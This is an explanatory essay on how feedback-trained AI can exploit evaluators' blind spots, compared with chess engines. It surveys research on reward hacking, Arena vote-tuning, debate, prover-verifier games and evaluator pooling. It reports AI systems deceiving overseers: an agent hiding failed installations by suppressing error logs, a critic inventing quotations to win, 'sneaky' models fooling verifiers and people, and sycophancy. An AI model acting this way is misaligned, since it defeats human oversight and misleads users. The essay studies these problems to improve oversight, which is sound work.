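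Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty that keeps both policies near the starting model. In this example, the penalized equilibrium multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{0.1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the penalty weight and 0.1 is the wrong answer's advantage in payoff. Ordinary RLHF multiplies them by about $e^{0.41/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a model that starts out giving each answer half the time ends up giving the wrong one 73% of the time under Nash learning and 98% under RLHF. Nash learning amplifies the bias less at the same penalty weight, but only because it measures the advantage in probabilities instead of log-odds. With a quarter of that weight, it also reaches 98%.

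The comparison with equilibrium play in chess is therefore partly misleading. A chess engine can ignore its human opponent, but in Nash learning the opponent is another policy and the human sets the payoffs.

Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarizing Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the final judge. Their best version beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons, while a policy trained only to beat the fixed starting model did so in 15%. They warn that the test doesn't establish which method is better, because the two approaches used different models of preference. The test also gives little evidence about human blind spots, since no person judged the summaries.

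Competition can even push a policy away from what judges want. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a Nash-trained policy that put too much weight on complexity and length, although 60% of annotators preferred a policy focused on coherence, correctness and helpfulness. The researchers suspect that the policy had already surpassed the small starting model on every quality, and then focused on those where it could still outdo itself.

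Researchers have since tried to make such methods less dependent on a single estimate of people's preferences. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, point out that Nash methods usually treat the learned preferences as the truth, so a narrow majority that is only noise can determine the result. Their version looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across all preferences within a chosen distance of the estimate. By their measure, turning a 60% preference into a tie takes a distance of about 0.02, while turning a 90% preference into one takes about 0.51. A modest distance therefore protects against errors in slim majorities but not against a strong bias that nearly all judges share.

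In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use a game to find errors in preference models. One language model writes an answer on which several preference models should agree, and a second language model sees it and writes an alternative meant to make them disagree. People can then label the comparisons that cause the most disagreement. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the preference models may all agree on a wrong preference, which the game would not detect. The new labels also come from people, so they can correct a preference model's wrong predictions of human judgements but not mistakes in those judgements.

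### Rewards from tests and proofs

The nearest counterpart to the rules of chess is a reward that a program can compute without anyone's opinion. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys where such rewards exist. A program can compare a maths answer with a known solution, run code against tests, check a formal proof, read the result of a game, or detect whether an action changed a software environment as intended. Creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents are much harder to check, because several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality may depend on context or later consequences. For these tasks, developers use learned substitutes for judgement instead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, uses a preference model as the main reward for open-ended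 tasks because no program can verify the answers.

A model can do well on checkable tasks while ignoring human psychology, just as a chess engine can when both sides start with equal pieces. But the checks differ in how completely they define success. Checkmate is a win by definition. Formal proof checking comes close, because any proof the checker accepts is valid, and people only need to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Comparing a model's final answer with a known one leaves the reasoning unchecked. Software tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of, and the coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained learned to exploit such gaps.

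A gap in a test suite is also a human mistake, made by whoever wrote the tests. Unlike an evaluator's judgment, though, a test doesn't get easier to pass when the code looks tidy or the explanation sounds confident. A developer can also add the missing case once, and it will apply to every later answer.

### What an evaluator can see

Chess players see the whole board. A player who misses a trap usually finds out within a few moves and can go through the game with an engine afterwards. An evaluator, however, may see only part of what a system did and may never learn that a verdict was wrong.

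The best-known example is the simulated robot hand from 2017 that learned to hover between the ball and the camera. The evaluators knew what a good grasp was, but they saw the hand from a single angle and couldn't judge depth well enough to recognize one.

Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, the evaluator sees only some consequences of a system's actions, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the actions by their expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats the resulting choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore trains the policy to maximize how good its behavior looks, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of how good it is, $J$.

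For any particular course of events, the evaluator may overestimate its value by some amount $E^+$ or underestimate it by some amount $E^-$. Averaging over everything the policy does gives

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Suppose that no policy both looks best and is best. Switching from a truly best policy to one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, it can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Lang and colleagues call a rise in overestimation deceptive inflation, because the system looks better by creating false beliefs. They call a fall in underestimation overjustification, because the system gives up real value to make its good work visible. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the same events always produce the same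 observations.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, this is the same gap between approval and accuracy that Zhou measured.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that it never tried the installation or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. Suppose a visible failure is worth −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, they value the empty log at −0.4. Hiding a failure then scores better than showing it, although it is worse. The agent has an incentive to hide failures until the evaluator puts that chance at 50% or more.

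Suspicion also has a downside. In their second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. An evaluator who suspects a silent agent of skipping the work will reward it for producing a long log, even though the evaluator would rather not read one.

The evaluator in this model doesn't tire and isn't swayed by flattery or a confident tone. Its errors come from beliefs that don't match what the policy does. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent value would equal the true value, even if the evaluator saw nothing. No real evaluator knows a model that well, especially while training is still changing it.

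Developers could also account for the evaluator's limited view when they learn the reward, but this only partly solves the problem. Even if they know exactly what the evaluator saw and believed, several reward functions may fit the feedback equally well, and some of them favor hiding errors. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the evaluator's view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The corrected method also requires developers to specify what the evaluator believes, which would be very hard for a real person and a complicated task.

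### Rankings decided by votes

Public rankings of language models seem to be the closest thing to a chess tournament, except that a human judge decides who wins. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, two anonymous models answer a visitor's prompt and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, much as chess turns results into ratings. A win means only that a voter, who has no set rules for judging, preferred one model's answer to the other's.

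Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete in the Arena. The paper contrasts the Arena, where the prompts keep changing, with chess, where the rules stay fixed and ratings from different years are therefore based on the same game. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that left the Arena early was scored on a different mix of tasks from later models.

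Singh and colleagues also found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% margin, luck alone would put the best of 27 identical copies about 20 points above its true score on average. This advantage comes from random errors in the votes and would fade as new votes came in. Choosing among versions that differ can also select for whatever voters overrate, and more votes wouldn't remove that advantage.

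In another experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on varying amounts of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. They then had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a Llama model on difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

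The model's win rate more than doubled while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, so a large rise in wins can occur without a gain in general knowledge. These results don't prove that the model learned to exploit voters, because it may have become better at the kinds of requests Arena visitors make.

Votes may also depend more on style as models improve. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (2025), Mattsson observes that when both answers to a maths prompt are accurate, a preference between them reinforces something other than accuracy, such as brevity or an authoritative voice.

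Llama 4 is the best-known case of a model tuned for these votes. Meta announced a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was a different model from the one it released (Interconnects, *Llama 4*). LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, which show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena added the released version, it ranked far lower, in 32nd place according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

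Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". But Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

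The episode shows that a company can tune a model for votes and rise many places in the ranking, but it is weaker evidence that the voters were mistaken. Someone who likes emoticons in a casual chat isn't making an error, and none of these accounts compares how accurate the two versions were. A chess rating doesn't raise this question, because a player who wins more games under the same rules is by definition scoring better at chess.

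### Shared aims and changeable rules

Two of the differences make feedback training safer than the game comparison suggests. First, evaluators and developers usually both want good answers. An evaluator can ask a model for its sources or its working, whereas a chess player can't ask the engine to point out its trap. On many prompts, the right answer also gets the most approval, so stronger optimization helps the user. In Chandna and colleagues' repaired reading experiment, for example, accuracy rose along with the reward.

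The second is that developers can change what counts as winning. An engine's trap stays legal however often people fall for it, and its wins stand. A developer who discovers a blind spot in evaluators can revise their instructions, add a test or withdraw the model. OpenAI began restoring the older GPT-4o within days of releasing a sycophantic version, and LMArena changed its policy after the dispute over Llama 4.

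However, shared aims give evaluators less reason to be on guard. Chess players expect traps and lose the game when they miss one, whereas an evaluator may lose nothing by approving a bad answer. People who enjoy being flattered may even prefer to be misled. On tasks whose answers can't be checked, a model also has no equivalent of sound play to fall back on, because the only available measure of a good answer includes the judges' mistakes.

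The power to change the rules helps less when nobody notices the mistake. GPT-4o's flattery was visible in its answers. But when an agent hides a failed installation, the log is empty, and if the evaluator approves the work, the developer sees only a satisfied user and has no reason to change anything. Because a chess player finds out who won, feedback training is more dangerous for hidden mistakes like this than the comparison with chess suggests.

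## How people adapt and how evaluators can be helped

Many chess players who lose to a trick watch for it the next time. In Kaufman's thread about the odds bots, one player reports winning about 20% of roughly 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot. The bot often escaped from lost endgames through stalemate, a draw in which the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move. The player says they have become much better at spotting this, and Kaufman reports a similar experience. Neither gives before-and-after results, so these are only impressions.

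In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, the Lichess user ArnieChipmunk, a candidate master, describes playing almost 1,000 games against the knight-odds bot. They scored about 1%, partly because they resigned most games within a few moves to wait for a particular opening. One line of that opening led to an endgame in which Black gave the extra piece back for a pawn and was still winning. The bot followed the same plan every time, although Stockfish rated a different defence higher. After several losses, ArnieChipmunk worked out where the rook and pawns belonged, improved a little with each attempt, and finally won.

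ArnieChipmunk attributes the bot's choice of plan to its training against imperfect opponents. A strategy tuned to average play is vulnerable to someone who stops playing that way, just as a player who always chooses paper is vulnerable to scissors. The bot also didn't adapt to its opponents. In December 2025, its network was a year old and had learned nothing from the games it had lost in the meantime.

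### More time at the board

Players also do better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's report on the Jerusalem tournament compares the rook-odds bot's results there with its blitz results against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

| | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Time per player | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move |
| Games | 59 | 31 |
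| Opponents' average rating | 2714 | 2166 |
| Leela's score | 75% | 71% |
| Leela's performance rating | 2909 | 2321 |

The author concludes that people play about 600 Elo better against Leela in classical games than in blitz. Leela also moved at blitz speed in the Jerusalem games, so only the humans gained much thinking time.

However, the two groups of opponents differed by 548 points in average rating, and the author allows for this only by using performance ratings. A performance rating is the opponents' average rating plus an adjustment for the score. Leela's 75% score adds 195 points and its 71% score adds 155, so the scores account for only 40 of the 588 points between the two performance ratings. The other 548 come from the difference between the groups.

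This method works if Leela's performance rating doesn't depend on its opponents' strength, but the report shows that it does. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2417, because stronger players are less willing to accept the early draws it offers by repeating moves. That figure reduces the gap to 492 points, and the gap might shrink further against grandmasters. The author puts the usual gap between blitz and classical chess at about 500 points, so the results don't establish that odds play makes the gap larger.

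Two other features of the tournament bias the estimate in opposite directions. Most of the rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23 and probably stronger than their ratings, so Leela's classical result is probably better than it looks. But anyone who won in the first round moved to knight odds for the second, which removed some of the most successful humans from the rook-odds games.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is plausible. Kaufman generally loses to the queen-odds bot at blitz and wins with more time, and differences in strength between players don't affect this comparison. In Jerusalem, Leela won mostly through deep complications that masters can usually solve given enough time. They still had to play very well to win. Every human who won at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

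### Why evaluators adapt more slowly

A chess player who spots a trap can punish it on the next move, but an evaluator's mistake takes longer to correct. Someone has to discover that a bad answer was approved and tell the evaluators, the evaluators have to mark such answers down, and the developer has to retrain the reward model on their new judgements. Until then, training continues to reward the error. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o within days because it could replace the whole model without waiting for a better reward. Evaluators also learn less from practice than ArnieChipmunk, who saw the result of every attempt, because they may never find out which of their verdicts were wrong.

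Extra time helps evaluators only if they can use it for a check that the model hasn't already learned to pass. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more wrong programs even though they checked a little more, but having an hour instead of ten minutes might have prevented this. A different kind of check may matter more than a longer one. For example, Zhou's automated judge had to commit to its own answer first.

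### Fresh judgements during training

As a policy changes, it produces answers unlike those the annotators originally compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate to predict how people would judge them. Developers can correct these predictions by collecting new judgements on the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model.

The reward model predicts that 90% of evaluators would accept the page of nonsense, but none would. Once evaluators have judged such pages, the predicted approval should fall to about zero. New judgements also lower the predicted approval of the wrong answer that 60% of evaluators accept, but only from 90% to 60%, because 60% is the correct prediction.

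Suppose the policy then finds a more persuasive version that fools 80% of evaluators. The next round of judgements teaches the reward model to predict 80% approval. Fresh judgements remove errors that belong only to the reward model, but they can add human errors that the earlier data didn't contain. For example, the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to manipulate some of them despite fresh feedback in every round.

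*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) measures the benefit and a related risk of updating evaluators as the policy changes, using automated evaluators instead of people. Its evaluator reads several answers from the current policy and writes yes-or-no criteria for telling them apart, and a separate model applies those criteria. After one round of training, the researchers continued training the policy with either the old evaluator or one updated on the policy's new answers. The updated evaluator produced larger gains than the old one and improved the policy on all four writing benchmarks.

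Part of the evaluator's reward is for criteria that split the answers, and this part is highest when half of them pass. It stays the same if every yes and no are swapped, so it can't distinguish a useful criterion from one that favours the worse answers. A question about bullet points could be rewarded as much as one about whether the answer is true. The researchers therefore also trained the evaluator on answers already ranked by quality. Without these, its average accuracy on six tests fell from 58.1% to 56.9%. The loss was small, but all six tests used existing answers, which nobody had optimized to exploit this evaluator.

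### Debate between models

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. An evaluator normally gains nothing by finding a model's error, but a rival debater benefits from finding one. The judge therefore gets help from a model with an incentive to look for tricks, at least when that model is defending the right answer.

The best-known test of debate with human judges is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters could read a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens, but the judges could not. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. The 21 judges, who had completed training and a selection phase, answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 78% after one model had argued for an answer assigned to it, right or wrong. After a debate, they answered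 88% correctly, about the same as the 89% that earlier researchers had reported for people who could read the stories.

In experiments with language models as judges, Khan and colleagues also generated up to 16 versions of each argument and selected the most persuasive. This made the judges less accurate when a single model argued its case, but more accurate in debates, because the debaters improved more when they defended the right answer. The effect of optimizing for a judge's approval can therefore depend on whether an opponent argues the other side.

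Verified quotations were important to this design because a debater who could invent passages might tell a consistent false story that the judge could not check. The judges also lacked the text, so some of debate's benefit came from supplying them with facts. This would matter less for evaluators who already have all the material.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can overcome a belief people already hold. They recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In each experiment, about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn.

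| Help for the judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the last three rows are statistically significant. But the people who saw a debate on their own started from a lower level than those who heard one model, so they had more room to improve. They still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time. Group discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

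After a debate, people were more often right when they were confident. Keeping only judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. A developer could train only on confident judgements, but would have to discard most of the data. This approach might stop working if the policy learned to make people confident in wrong answers.

Debate is less reliable when language models are the judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic could agree or disagree with another model's answer to a programming or logic problem. This helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, lowering the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic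 had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without testing them. Rounds after the first critique added little benefit.

A single critique would also help human evaluators and take few resources to produce. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although some critiques described flaws that did not exist.

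### A critic that learns with the policy

Kenton and colleagues used debate during training, where the policy has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. One model learned both to solve maths problems and to criticize solutions, and the critic received the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not win.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without one it peaked at about 73% and then declined. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no improvement in preliminary tests. The learning critic resembles a chess opponent who practises, except that the critic adapts as part of the training.

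The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured objections, and by late in training it rarely agreed that a solution was correct. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, although the solver's replies became more aggressive. No humans judged these exchanges, so the experiment doesn't show whether human evaluators would resist the same tactics.

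### Practice with misleading solutions

Developers can also train a model to mislead the judge and use its attempts to improve the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, the verifier, to recognize correct solutions. They also trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier became harder to fool during training.

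The researchers then asked people to check the solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, people judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's solutions less accurately. Training against a small verifier can therefore make honest work easier for people to check. But the drop in accuracy on the sneaky model's solutions is unusually direct evidence that tricks learned against an automated judge can also work on people. The method needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, so its use for other tasks depends on whether clear writing carries over to them.

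### Feedback after the consequences

Some errors become obvious once a user acts on an answer. For example, a shop's chatbot might say that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer may rate the answer highly straight away, but would probably rate it much lower after the television is delivered.

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) imitate this delay by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation. For shopping, restaurant and course advice, this method produced better-aligned models than immediate feedback did, including in tests with people. Delayed feedback removes the reward for raising false expectations, since the evaluator no longer has to predict what will happen. But it can't expose an error whose effects never appear in the outcome, such as a false historical claim that the user goes on believing.

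### The limits of pooling evaluators

Employing several evaluators per answer seems a simpler remedy. It works well for errors that differ from person to person. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each evaluator's error into a part $c$ that all evaluators share and an individual part $u$. If the individual parts are independent and equally variable, the error in the average score of $J$ evaluators has the variance

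$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Suppose the shared variance is 1 and the individual variance is 4. The total variance of the average judgment is 5 with one evaluator, 2 with four and 1.04 with a hundred, and adding more evaluators never brings it below 1.

A policy that searches for high scores can exploit whatever error remains in the evaluators' average score. Afrin and Shihab show that when the policy chooses the best-scoring of $K$ answers, the expected overestimate from errors that vary between answers is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ bounds how widely the error in the average score can vary. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles this limit. Adding evaluators lowers $v$, but not below the level set by the errors they share.

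Agreement among evaluators can't rule out a shared error. If five evaluators all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all of them overrated it. Disagreement can reveal individual errors, but detecting a shared one requires outside evidence, such as a known answer or a test.

In a small audit, four automated judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. On a set of maths problems, averaging five judges instead of using one raised the share of selected answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points. Pooling helped there, but much less than one would expect from the number of judges.

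Majority voting can make a mistake more likely when most evaluators tend to make it. If each evaluator independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 65% of the time. If the chance is 40%, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. This may be why voting worked well in the experiment by Carro and colleagues after debate had moved most people towards the right answer.

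They also tested panels of language models instructed to start from true or false beliefs. Panels of seven judges did not reliably do better than panels of three. When three copies of the same model discussed a case, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these mixed panels were also instructed to have different personalities, so the improvement may not come from the choice of models. Variety helps when it adds a judge that doesn't share the mistake, but a developer can't tell from the votes alone whether it has.
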